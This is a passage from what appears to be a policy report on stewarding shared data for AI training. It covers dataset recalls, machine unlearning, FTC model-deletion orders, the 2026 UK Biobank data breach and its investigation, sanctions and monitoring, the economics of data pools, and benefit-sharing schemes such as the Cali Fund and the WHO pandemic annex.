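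Protecting records also doesn't guarantee that a model stays within what participants consented to. People usually agree to specific uses of their DNA, and *Regulating genome language models* points out that a generative model can produce insights that go beyond those uses.

### Recalling a dataset

A steward may discover after release that a dataset contains material it should never have included, or contributors may change their minds about sharing their data. The recalls of four well-known datasets show that the outcome of a recall depends heavily on what users agreed to at the start.

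In 2022, BigCode, a research collaboration led by the AI companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed computer code. Programmers can search the collection for their own code and ask BigCode to remove it. To download The Stack, users must agree to update their copy to the newest version BigCode specifies, which leaves out the removed code. Anyone who hosts a copy for others must hold those users to the same terms.

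This makes recall part of the original terms, so users can't claim a right to keep the old version. Users also have to log in, which gives BigCode a way to contact them, but BigCode can't see whether they replace their files. The duty applies only to copies of the dataset, not to models already trained on it. Before it trained its own model, StarCoder, BigCode honoured the opt-out requests it had received. A programmer who opted out later could get code removed from the next version of The Stack, but not from StarCoder's weights.

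LAION-5B, a collection of image links and captions from the web, came with no such duty to update. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from child-protection organisations.

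LAION also had to help people clean the copies they already held. A plain list of the removed links would have given them a directory of illegal images, so LAION removed many harmless links as well. Users could then compare the old and new versions and delete everything missing from the new one, without learning which links were illegal. Other stewards could use this method whenever a recall notice might spread the dangerous material, but it works only for users who choose to apply it.

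The models took longer to deal with. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, was trained on images from LAION-5B. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway left the model on Hugging Face until August 2024, then took it down and described the removal as the planned retirement of an old research model. By then other people had copies, and some uploaded the model there again.

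Withdrawing a dataset without a replacement or clear instructions worked worst. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of people on its campus. Drawing on about 1,000 papers, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021) that researchers kept using both datasets after the withdrawals. Copies remained available elsewhere, along with altered versions under other names and models trained on the originals. A researcher who downloaded an altered version might never learn that the source had been withdrawn.

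Some of this continued use was probably innocent, because taking down a web page doesn't tell people who already have the data what to do with it. A steward should leave the page up, replace the download link with a notice that explains the withdrawal, and tell users to delete their copies. It should also keep a list of known derivatives so it can warn their publishers. For the heart pool this would be fairly easy, since the charity knows every approved user.

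### Removing data from a finished model

The surest way to remove a record's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model from scratch without that record. This might take hours for a small heart-risk model, but retraining a large general-purpose model after every withdrawal would be unrealistically expensive. Meta reported that the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million processor-hours to train, which would cost roughly $60 million at $2 an hour.

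A steward can reduce the cost by collecting withdrawals and requiring the developer to leave the withdrawn records out of the next version. That seems a fair compromise for a medical model whose developer already updates it every year. The records would still influence the old version, so the developer should also have to stop offering it.

Developers can also plan for removals before they train. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. When someone withdraws their record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. On a dataset of shopping records, this made removals 4.63 times faster than full retraining, but on a harder image-recognition task it was only 1.36 times faster. Each model also has less data to learn from.

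The saving can disappear if many people withdraw at once. In the month after the marketplace listings became public, 158 UK Biobank participants confirmed that they were withdrawing, and most of them wanted no further use of their data. If a developer had divided UK Biobank's records at random into 20 parts and trained a model on each, the 158 would almost certainly have included someone from every part, so the developer would have had to retrain all 20 models.

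Differential privacy helps when a single patient withdraws. If ε is small, the model is already close to one that training without that patient's data might have produced, so little influence is left to remove. But the guarantee weakens as more patients withdraw. Protection of ε = 0.1 for one patient becomes ε = 15.8 for a group of 158, which guarantees almost nothing.

Most research on "unlearning" pursues an approach that takes less computation, in which the developer briefly trains the finished model to stop producing the unwanted material. This can change the model's answers to ordinary questions, but the information may remain in the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities still retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed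 to lose. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the same weights with less numerical precision, a routine way to save memory.

A steward shouldn't accept this kind of unlearning as deletion, because someone who downloads the model could bring the data back by accident. It may still be useful as a stopgap for a model offered only online, where the developer controls the weights and can block attempts to extract records while training a replacement.

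Deleting the whole model avoids having to determine what data remains in it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered both Facebook users' data and the algorithms derived from it, but the company was already bankrupt.

The 2021 order against Everalbum is a better test. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about this and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, and ordered it to delete those photos and the models it had developed with customers' pictures. But Everalbum had already closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and released a newer model that it said used none of the customers' photos, so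 the order did not stop its business.

The FTC has since used the same remedy against larger companies. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its face-recognition images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside firms to do the same.

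These orders make it less profitable to train on data first and deal with objections later. But they applied to models that the companies or their suppliers still controlled, not to models that thousands of strangers had downloaded. A steward can't issue such an order, but it can put the same duty in its data agreement, as NIH has done, and require the developer to delete any model trained in breach of the terms. That clause would be most useful if the agreement also barred the developer from publishing the weights until the steward had checked how the developer trained the model.

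## How breaches have been found and punished

A contract can require a developer to delete any model it trained in breach of the terms, but somebody has to discover the breach first. UK Biobank and NIH have both controlled access to their data for more than a decade, and outsiders exposed many of their best-known breaches. The outsiders included an anonymous researcher, newspaper reporters and scientists who had read a suspicious paper.

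### Nine days in April

On 14 April 2026, a researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that participants' records were for sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba website where people sell things to one another. The researcher, presumably based in China, asked to stay anonymous. By 17 April, staff had examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer participant-level data, and at least one of these seemed to cover all 500,000 participants, according to *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026).

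Analysts used the participant numbers to trace the data to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital told UK Biobank that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account involving a temporary employee. The third dataset matched a project led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, and in June UK Biobank still had no explanation of how the seller got it.

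UK Biobank had trouble getting the listings removed. It wrote to the hospitals and to Alibaba's takedown address, and hired a Chinese law firm to send notices. On 20 April it asked the British government for help, and by the next morning the listings it had reported seemed to be gone. Alibaba then set up automatic searches for new ones. On 28 April the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that more had appeared anyway, and that he expected others because researchers had downloaded so much data before 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

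| Date | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 14 April | UK Biobank's incident team |
| 15 April | Its chief executive |
| 17 April | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator |
| 20 April | The government |
| 21 April | UK Biobank's full board |
| 23 April | Parliament, researchers and the public |
| 28 April to 7 May | Participants, through individual emails and letters |

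Many participants therefore heard the news from the media first. UK Biobank found that this delay caused more dissatisfaction than anything else. It spread 313,000 emails over four days, partly so that email providers wouldn't treat them as spam, and posted letters to another 112,000 people. The last letters went out more than three weeks after the tip.

UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals. The last two were on the project whose participant numbers appeared in the third listing. The June report doesn't record a ban on the Shanghai hospital. At the government's request, UK Biobank also closed its platform to all researchers worldwide.

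### What investigators could not establish

UK Biobank reported itself to the ICO, the Charity Commission and the ethics committee that oversees its research approval. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators made a separate enquiry, which UK Biobank says was about whether someone outside the charity had obtained or disclosed personal data illegally. UK Biobank's board also set up the Oversight Committee, which reported in June.

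The committee acknowledged large gaps in what it knew. It relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had little opportunity to check them. It didn't know who the sellers were working for, if anyone, or who would have profited. Its report also doesn't give the date when the data left the platform, so it doesn't show how long the breach went unnoticed.

Some early statements were also incomplete. On the day of the closure, a minister told the House of Commons that this was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation. The hospitals later told UK Biobank that, in two of the three cases, unauthorised people had logged in as someone else. The independent expert who advised the committee noted that staff had to keep revising their early assessments, including ones they had used to brief the government.

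The statement that nobody bought the data is also uncertain, because it relies on what Alibaba told the government and UK Biobank. Xianyu can't deliver data, so sellers have to send it some other way, and some listings mentioned an online storage service. A buyer and seller who met on Xianyu could have completed the deal elsewhere without leaving a purchase record on the site. Sellers were also willing to hand over data. A monitoring firm working for UK Biobank obtained five datasets through the listings, four containing public statistics and one containing participants' records.

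A second anonymous researcher wrote to UK Biobank on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. Analysts couldn't trace the sample dataset the researcher supplied, but they linked a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University. UK Biobank told the university to have its data removed, confirm deletion and explain its relationship with the company. The investigation was still open when the committee reported.

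### Objections to the investigation

The harshest criticism came from the campaign group medConfidential, in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*. It objected that the committee's terms of reference covered only the marketplace listings and left out more than 500 other exposures of participants' data, which it said UK Biobank had admitted privately. It also complained that the committee ignored Yale University. A minister had told the Commons that Yale broke the rules, and UK Biobank's chief executive had cited Yale to the BBC as evidence that the problem wasn't confined to China.

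medConfidential criticised the committee's methods too. The committee interviewed seven executives and two participants, all on one day, and no other staff. UK Biobank's own general counsel served as its secretary.

The complaint about scope is partly fair. The report discusses accidental uploads and old downloads and recommends action on both, but it doesn't count the uploads or examine any of them. The complaint about interviews is stronger, because the committee didn't interview junior staff who handled access requests or security alerts, and they might have known about warnings that the executives missed or played down.

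The committee's membership was also a problem, because some members were reviewing a system they had helped to run. All five already held posts on UK Biobank's committees, and one chaired the committee that decides on access. Their knowledge of the organisation helped them report within six weeks of the closure. A steward could get both speed and independence by asking insiders for a quick report and outsiders for a slower one.

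Most of the scientists whose reactions the Science Media Centre collected praised the report, and one called it independent. At least two supporters had ties to UK Biobank, one as an active user and the other as a member of its access committee. Louise Thomas, who researches medical imaging, thought the report excellent but wanted to know what legal action would follow, and suggested that the offending institutions might pay for the new output checks.

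### Downloads that nobody had accounted for

The missing deletion letters were a slower failure, which UK Biobank didn't need an informant to find. Before August 2024 it had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. In June 2026 about 700 institutions whose agreements had ended still hadn't confirmed deletion, despite reminders. The Oversight Committee didn't say that these 700 were among the 1,500, so the two numbers don't give a failure rate, although medConfidential treated the second group as a share of the first. An institution that didn't send a letter may still have deleted the data. The committee added that some institutions may have taken records off the platform after the 2024 ban on downloads, but gave no number.

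UK Biobank had plenty of time to act. It began supplying data in 2012 on three-year agreements, so the first deletions could have fallen due around 2015. In April 2026 Vallance told the Lords that UK Biobank was recontacting all the institutions, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). In August UK Biobank announced that it would hire the accounting firm KPMG and the standards organisation BSI to collect evidence of deletion from about 1,000 institutions. UK Biobank's *Data deletion Inspections* (2026) cites "extreme and unavoidable urgency" as the reason for skipping competitive bids.

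Outside inspectors should learn more than UK Biobank did from a signed letter, because they can ask for evidence such as deletion logs and compare it with records of what each project downloaded.

Until the closure, institutions that ignored the reminders seem to have lost little, and those with no further projects had no access left to lose. UK Biobank could have made the duty easier to enforce by taking a deposit at the start and returning it when the institution proved it had deleted the data.

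### Participants' data in published code

Researchers have also accidentally exposed data by uploading it to GitHub with their analysis code. One such file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

There are at least three public counts of these exposures, and they differ widely.

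- By March 2026, UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices.
- In April, an Oxford academic described the marketplace listings as the "198th known exposure" since the previous summer.
- In June, medConfidential gave its figure of more than 500.

The counts probably measure different things. One notice can name several repositories (GitHub's term for project folders), and some researchers remove files when asked, without a notice. Most of the 197 exposures before the listings were probably repositories, but nobody broke the figure down in the debate where a peer quoted it. Vallance told the Lords that there had been many breaches, most of them "not very significant", but did not give a number.

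UK Biobank used copyright notices because American law makes them a fast way to get material removed. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website is generally not liable for material its users post if it removes the material promptly after a valid complaint from the copyright owner. GitHub therefore has good reason to act within days, without a court order. UK Biobank has no contract with GitHub to enforce, and a complaint to a privacy regulator could take months.

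Copyright is a weak basis for removing medical facts. A user who objects can send a counter-notice, and GitHub may then restore the file unless UK Biobank sues. Takedown notices work mainly because researchers who have posted patients' records by mistake don't want to defend doing so.

UK Biobank stresses that the exposed files contained no names or addresses. Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, reply that the combination of ordinary facts in a health record is often unique to one person. They point out that the Guardian identified one participant from two easily known facts. UK Biobank doesn't count this as a breach of anonymity because the participant cooperated, but a relative or colleague might know the same two facts without the participant's help.

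The Guardian published its investigation on 14 March. UK Biobank made training on code repositories mandatory from 31 March, and gave researchers until 30 April to check their old code and register their accounts. It also required them to run a checking tool before posting anything new. UK Biobank says in its policy that it now identifies exposed data within 24 hours, and that offenders risk permanent bans and legal proceedings. Identifying data that quickly depends on its software searching the right sites and recognising the data.

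### Misuse of NIH data

In two cases at NIH, researchers had approval to use data but used it for a forbidden purpose. In 2019 a tenured professor at Cleveland State University co-wrote a paper claiming that genetic ancestry helps to explain differences in intelligence between racial groups. The paper used data that the professor had obtained through NIH, from a study of children and young people in Philadelphia. Other scientists complained. NIH concluded that the professor had broken its terms, including the limit on what the data could be used for, and cut off the professor's access for three years. The university dismissed the professor in 2022. The professor sued, arguing that the university was punishing unpopular research, and lost.

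In January 2026 the New York Times reported a second, larger case, in which a group of fringe researchers had used NIH data on more than 20,000 American children in papers making similar claims. The parents had agreed to research on matters such as brain development. The papers had already been circulating for years, and a data steward cannot recall published claims by cancelling a researcher's login.

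Rocher and Morley recount that in 2024 a team promoting racist pseudoscience claimed on film to have obtained UK Biobank data. The claim doesn't prove that the team had participants' records, but UK Biobank learned of it from outside sources rather than its own monitoring.

The Philadelphia case was discovered because the professor published a paper that used the children's data to compare racial groups. NIH relies on users to report their own security failures, so a low count of reported incidents could mean that users are careful or that they don't report failures.

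NIH suspended one user, and the university then ended that user's career there, a much heavier penalty. UK Biobank instead banned whole hospitals, including researchers who had never met the people who exported the data. Banning a hospital gives its managers a reason to supervise their staff, but it also punishes colleagues who followed the rules.

| Breach | How it came to light | Time to detection | Sanction | Whether the steward recovered the data |
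|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from Second Xiangya and Tongji for sale | An anonymous tip, and the search that followed | Unknown | Both hospitals banned, and the platform closed to everyone | The hospitals reported deletion, which UK Biobank couldn't verify |
| Records from the Shanghai project for sale | The same search | Unknown | Two hospitals on another project banned, pending the investigation | No confirmation by June |
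| Records in a company's training materials | A second anonymous tip | Unknown | A formal demand to Soochow University | No confirmation by June |
| Downloads kept after agreements ended | Missing confirmations at about 700 institutions | Up to about a decade | Reminders, then no access until they comply | Inspections began in late 2026 |
| Accidental uploads to GitHub | UK Biobank's searches, outside researchers and reporters | Within 24 hours for new uploads, according to UK Biobank; unknown for older ones | Takedown notices, with bans possible | Public files removed, but saved copies remain |
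| Philadelphia data used for claims about race | Scientists who read the paper | After publication in 2019 | Three years without access, and dismissal by the university | The findings remain public |
| Data on more than 20,000 children used for similar claims | A newspaper investigation | Years after the first papers | Unclear | The findings remain public |

### Too little monitoring, and penalties at the extremes

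The lasting communities Ostrom studied combined close monitoring with penalties that started small. Data pools have no equivalent of the neighbouring farmers who kept watch, but the two tips to UK Biobank appear to have come from fellow researchers. This suggests that some users will report misuse even when they lose nothing from it.

Both asked for anonymity, which suggests they expected trouble if colleagues found out. Castellón's accusers shared in the fine, but UK Biobank's first informant got no reward. The report also led to a closure that may have stopped the informant's own work. The next researcher who sees a suspicious listing could reasonably hesitate to report it. A steward that wants more tips should offer a confidential way to report and avoid punishing everyone for what an informant reveals.

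UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, and the independent expert thought that UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the tip. Outside audits can miss breaches too. NHS England reviewed UK Biobank's procedures for sublicensing data and rated the risk as low, based on the type of data and the evidence presented to the auditors. An audit like that can show that a procedure exists, but it can't show what a postgraduate in another country does with a borrowed login.

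The sanctions were also far from graduated. An institution could ignore its duty to delete data for years and receive reminders. Yet every researcher lost access to the platform on the same morning because of what a few people had done. The June report shows little sign of the suspensions, fines or compulsory audits that would make up the middle of Ostrom's scale. It doesn't mention a claim for damages, although UK Biobank's agreement lifts the cap on liability when an institution shares data without permission. The committee did recommend that UK Biobank review the use of "more extensive sanctions".

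Ostrom's farmers could keep fines low because theft was easy to see, but small penalties might not deter anyone in a data pool. A person who weighs the risks will compare the gain from cheating with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a steward catches one cheat in 20, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain to deter that person.

Severe penalties encourage people to hide mistakes. Collins has warned researchers that posting participants' data with their code is a material breach and will bring sanctions. A student who posts data this way and notices an hour later has to choose between reporting the mistake and quietly deleting the file. The steward needs that report because someone may already have copied the data.

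A pool could resolve this by punishing concealment more than error. The heart charity's scale might look like this:

- For an accidental upload that the team reports itself, the charity requires the team to remove the file and repeat its training.
- If the charity discovers the upload first, it suspends the team for three months.
- For a shared login, it removes the lender's access and audits the institution at the institution's expense.
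- For a deliberate sale, it bans those responsible, claims damages and reports them to the authorities. It bans the whole institution if managers knew or refuse to cooperate.

Inoue, writing after the breach, argues for keeping the existing review of applications and adding continuous oversight after approval, in proportion to the risk. Nature's *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) similarly calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate sanctions. Such an agreement would help with the hardest part of the UK Biobank case, in which a British charity had to rely on Chinese hospitals to investigate their own staff. Governments would have to negotiate it, but a steward can write its own scale of penalties without waiting for them.

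Ostrom also wanted monitors to answer to the people who depend on the resource, but UK Biobank's participants had little power. Vallance told the Lords that UK Biobank had been required since 2024 to install an airlock, and that the government had asked again in January 2026. UK Biobank still had none in April. Participants couldn't enforce the requirement or vote out the board. They could only withdraw, as 158 did in the first month. Earlier news stories about Chinese researchers' access had led to 166 withdrawals.

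### How many breaches nobody sees

Every breach in the table is one that somebody detected. If a steward knows of K breaches and detects a share d of them, the true number is about

K / d

Nobody knows what share of the datasets offered for sale UK Biobank detected. If it detected half, the three it found would mean there were six in all, and if it detected one in 20, there would have been 60.

How people look for breaches also affects what they find. All three datasets came from Chinese hospitals, but the informant had pointed UK Biobank to a Chinese marketplace, and UK Biobank's June report doesn't describe a similar search of marketplaces elsewhere. About one in five successful applications had also come from China, according to Rocher and Morley. The listings therefore can't show that Chinese institutions break the rules more often than others. The number of known GitHub exposures will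 likewise rise when UK Biobank searches more thoroughly, even if researchers become more careful.

In its own risk assessment, UK Biobank reports that it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation, and expresses this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. But someone who identified a neighbour in a leaked file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The figure counts only the cases UK Biobank has learned of, so it can't serve as an estimate of the risk.

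A steward can partly measure what its monitoring misses. It could ask an outside firm to post 50 fake datasets, in the steward's usual format, on code sites and marketplaces, and then count how many its monitoring finds. If it finds 45 on code sites and none on marketplaces, it knows to spend more on monitoring marketplaces. The datasets would have to describe invented people, and the firm would need to remove them quickly so that nobody mistook them for real records.

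A random audit is the best tool for retained copies. If inspectors visited 100 institutions chosen at random from 1,000 and found forbidden copies at 12, the steward could estimate that about 120 of the 1,000 have them, with a likely range of roughly 70 to 200. The Oversight Committee instead recommended a "risk-based" audit, which sends inspectors to the most suspicious institutions. That should catch more offenders per visit, but it can't show how common the problem is among the rest. UK Biobank could reserve some of its inspections for randomly chosen institutions and treat the result as a minimum, since inspectors will miss well-hidden copies.

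## Who contributes, who pays and who free-rides

Inspections, secure computers, logs and staff training all cost money. UK Biobank can ask researchers to accept these burdens because they have no other lawful source for its records. A steward with less unusual data has to consider whether organisations will join at all, and whether those that do will supply any data.

### Ten organisations and one pool

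Suppose ten organisations could each contribute records to a pool. Preparing and updating the records costs a contributor 5 a year, in any unit of money, and each contribution is worth 1 a year to every organisation, including the one that made it. If all ten contribute, each receives 10 and pays 5, so it gains 5. If only nine contribute, the tenth receives 9 and pays nothing. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

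Each organisation does better by withholding, whatever the others do. If k others contribute, an organisation that withholds gains k, and one that contributes gains

(k + 1) − 5 = k − 4

An organisation is therefore always 4 worse off if it contributes than if it withholds. If all ten withhold, the pool stays empty and each misses a gain of 5. Economists call this problem free riding, which means benefiting from a shared resource without sharing its costs.

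If only contributors have access, an organisation no longer gains by withholding its records. One that does so now gets 0 instead of 9, while one that joins nine others still gains 5. This is also why Ostrom's principles start with clear boundaries.

But the limit doesn't get a pool started. The first organisation to contribute pays 5 for a pool worth 1. Members break even with five contributors and gain only once a sixth joins, so each organisation has a reason to wait for the others. A steward can avoid this with an agreement that takes effect only once enough organisations, say eight, have signed it.

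### How much the duties can cost

Safety duties make membership more expensive. Let s be what the duties cost each member a year, and let v be what a member could gain by leaving and using another source, such as public data or records from a broker. A member stays only if

10 − 5 − s ≥ v

With v = 3, the duties can cost each member at most 2. If the steward demands audits and safety tests that cost 3, each member gains only 2 and does better elsewhere. A pool can therefore impose duties that cost members no more than its advantage over other sources. Members who consider only their own gains will leave if the duties exceed that limit, even if those duties would prevent far more harm to the public than they cost.

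The limit also depends on how many members there are, because each one adds data.

| Members | Gain before duties | Most the duties can cost if v = 3 | Most they can cost with no other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | Members leave even without duties | 2 |

If a steward imposes the heaviest duties that members will accept, losing one member can make the rest leave. Suppose the duties reduce each member's gain by 2, and one of the ten members drops out after a budget cut. The other nine now gain 9 − 5 − 2 = 2 each, which is less than the 3 they could get elsewhere, so they leave too. If the duties had reduced each member's gain by only 1, the pool would have survived one departure, but not two.

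The simple formula ignores that some duties attract contributors. Many hospitals won't share records with a pool that has poor security. If a stricter rule persuades two more hospitals to join, every member gains 2 from their data, so the rule can impose a burden of up to 2 on each member without making anyone worse off. A steward can therefore ask more of contributors for duties they want for their own sake than for duties that protect outsiders, such as testing what harm a released model could help someone do.

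The formula also treats members as identical. A company with a huge collection of its own might have a v of 6 and wouldn't join even if the steward asked only for data.

### Open release in genomics

The scientists who first sequenced the human genome contributed for years to a pool that was open to everyone, although the arithmetic predicts that nobody would. In February 1996, leaders of the main sequencing centres met their funders in Bermuda and agreed to put stretches of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters online for anyone to use, if possible within 24 hours. The centres kept to this largely because NIH, the US Department of Energy and Wellcome were paying for the sequencing and expected the data to be released. A centre that held data back saved no money, though it might have gained a head start on publishing.

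The openness also helped a competitor. Celera, founded in 1998 to sequence the genome privately, combined the public project's data with its own and sold subscriptions to its database, which the Bermuda rules allowed. Celera restricted access to its own sequences, and the economist Heidi Williams later found that these restrictions reduced subsequent research and product development on the genes concerned by roughly 20 to 30%. Shutting out non-contributors can therefore prevent useful work, a drawback that the example of the ten organisations leaves out.

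Participants at a January 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale extended rapid release to other large projects that produce data for general use. They also asked users to credit the people who produced the data and let them publish the first full analysis. This was a professional courtesy that no contract required. NIH later wrote similar waiting periods into its terms for some controlled-access data. In 2009, researchers at Yale retracted a paper on the genetics of addiction because they had published it before the waiting period ended.

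The Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale rules are good evidence that funders can get data released. They don't show that users of an open pool would accept demanding safety duties, because waiting a few months to publish is a light duty. Users who dislike the terms can also download the data anyway.

### Head starts and members-only models

UK Biobank has raised money by selling early access to its data. Sequencing the whole genomes of its 500,000 participants cost £200 million. The British government and Wellcome paid half. Four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) paid the other half, an average of £25 million each, and could use the data nine months before other researchers.

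Any of the four companies could have refused, waited nine months and then applied for the same data at the ordinary fee, provided the others still paid. They presumably thought the head start was worth the money or feared that the project would be smaller without them. Temporary exclusion does less damage than Celera's because everyone eventually gets access. But once the nine months are over, the steward has little power over safety unless the companies also want the next batch of data.

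Drug companies have also pooled data to train AI. From 2019 to 2022, in a project called MELLODDY, ten of them trained shared models on their private records of how molecules behaved in laboratory tests. They used federated training, so no company saw another's records, and outsiders didn't get the models. The project reported that its models were up to 4% better at sorting active molecules from inactive ones, and could make confident predictions for up to 10% more kinds of molecules.

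These gains are modest because each company already had a large collection. This means v in the formula was high, so the project could impose few duties that its members didn't want. The members did accept the expense of keeping their molecules secret from one another, because none would have joined without that secrecy.

Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in 2025 to let small biotechnology firms use models trained on its research data, which cost the company more than $1 billion to produce. In return, the firms contribute training data. A start-up with results for only a few hundred molecules has no comparable alternative, so it might accept a requirement that would drive away a large drug company. The operators of a shared data pool could use similar bargaining power to impose safety duties on small developers, but the largest developers would be the hardest to hold to them.

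### GISAID and the power of a pool without rivals

GISAID, a database of virus sequences, grew out of a dispute over sharing bird flu samples and data. Indonesia stopped sending samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) around the start of 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia couldn't afford. Scientists in many countries also worried that others would publish their data before they could.

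GISAID is the best example of a data pool that grew because its users had duties. It opened in 2008 with terms designed to reassure laboratories that were unwilling to use fully open databases. Users must register under their real names, credit the laboratory that supplied a sequence, try to collaborate with it, and not pass the data on. These terms attracted such laboratories, and during the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world submitted more than 15 million coronavirus genomes.

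GISAID's success also gave its managers power over researchers. In March 2023, an international group found sequences in GISAID that Chinese scientists had collected at the Huanan market in Wuhan. Some samples contained both the coronavirus and raccoon dog DNA, which was relevant to how the pandemic started. GISAID temporarily cut off members of the group, saying they had broken its rules on working with contributors. The researchers replied that they had contacted the Chinese team and offered to collaborate. The following month, *Science* published an investigation that raised questions about who controlled GISAID. In it, other scientists described losing access without a clear explanation.

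Researchers who lost access to GISAID had no full substitute, because many laboratories had deposited their sequences only there. When v is low, a steward can insist on safety but can also treat users unfairly. The steward of such a pool should give written reasons for every suspension and let users appeal to somebody independent.

Competition is another check. In 2024 a group of scientists launched Pathoplexus, a database that lets contributors restrict the use of their sequences for up to a year before they become open. Researchers who distrust GISAID now have an alternative for some viruses. But if data pools compete by imposing fewer obligations on users, safety duties may be among the first they drop.

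### Asking users for money

Some schemes let users take data freely and ask them to pay afterwards. Governments created the Cali Fund in 2024 under the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity to collect money from companies that profit from genetic sequence data. Since February 2025, the fund has asked companies to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. These include companies in drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services that use genetic data. The money is for conservation and the communities that protect nature.

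By the end of 2025 the fund had received $1,000, all from one company, TierraViva AI. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) also records $7 in interest and a $10 administration fee. By 20 October 2026, three companies had contributed a total of $7,085 and two others had pledged another $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

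Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, identified 21,690 companies large enough to pay and estimated that together they would owe the fund $3.6 billion a year. In its first 20 months, the fund collected about $2 for every $1 million that it could have raised in one year of full participation. Makowska-Curran's estimate of $0.9 billion a year for "realistic voluntary uptake" now looks optimistic, even allowing for her warning that the early years will bring in less than an established scheme would.

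The main reason is that companies get the data whether or not they pay. Under the revenue rate, a drug company with sales of $10 billion would owe $10 million a year. If it refuses, it can still download every sequence in the public databases. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that without strong and consistent incentives, companies may see little point in paying while their rivals don't. A policy adviser at another organisation said that no country had a law to encourage payment or was even discussing one.

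Drug companies give other reasons. Their international federation told AFP that the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026) report in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* that the federation had lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Companies also want proof of payment that every country will accept, so that they don't pay twice for the same data, which is a reasonable request that governments could meet.

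Governments discussed the fund at a conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, where they approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept payment voluntary and the rates unchanged. It proposed temporary annual certificates for companies that pay, so a company that refused would still lose only a certificate. It also proposed a working group to develop the scheme before the next conference, in 2028. Until then, the fund could start spending only if it reached $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had collected.

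An older WHO scheme has done much better. Under its 2011 framework for pandemic flu, companies that use WHO's network of flu laboratories are asked for a share of $28 million a year, and they have paid more than $200 million so far. Vaccine makers have a reason to pay because they depend on the virus samples the network supplies. That dependence may weaken now that companies can build some viruses from genetic sequences, which can be copied without limit.

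### The WHO annex

WHO's members have spent years trying to agree on a similar exchange for other dangerous pathogens. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, known as PABS. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. The agreement's target is for participating manufacturers to offer WHO 20% of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex.

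The Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex was still unfinished in early December 2026. In May, governments gave themselves another year to negotiate. In September, they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without agreement, although Brazil's ambassador described considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for submitting a final text to its annual assembly.

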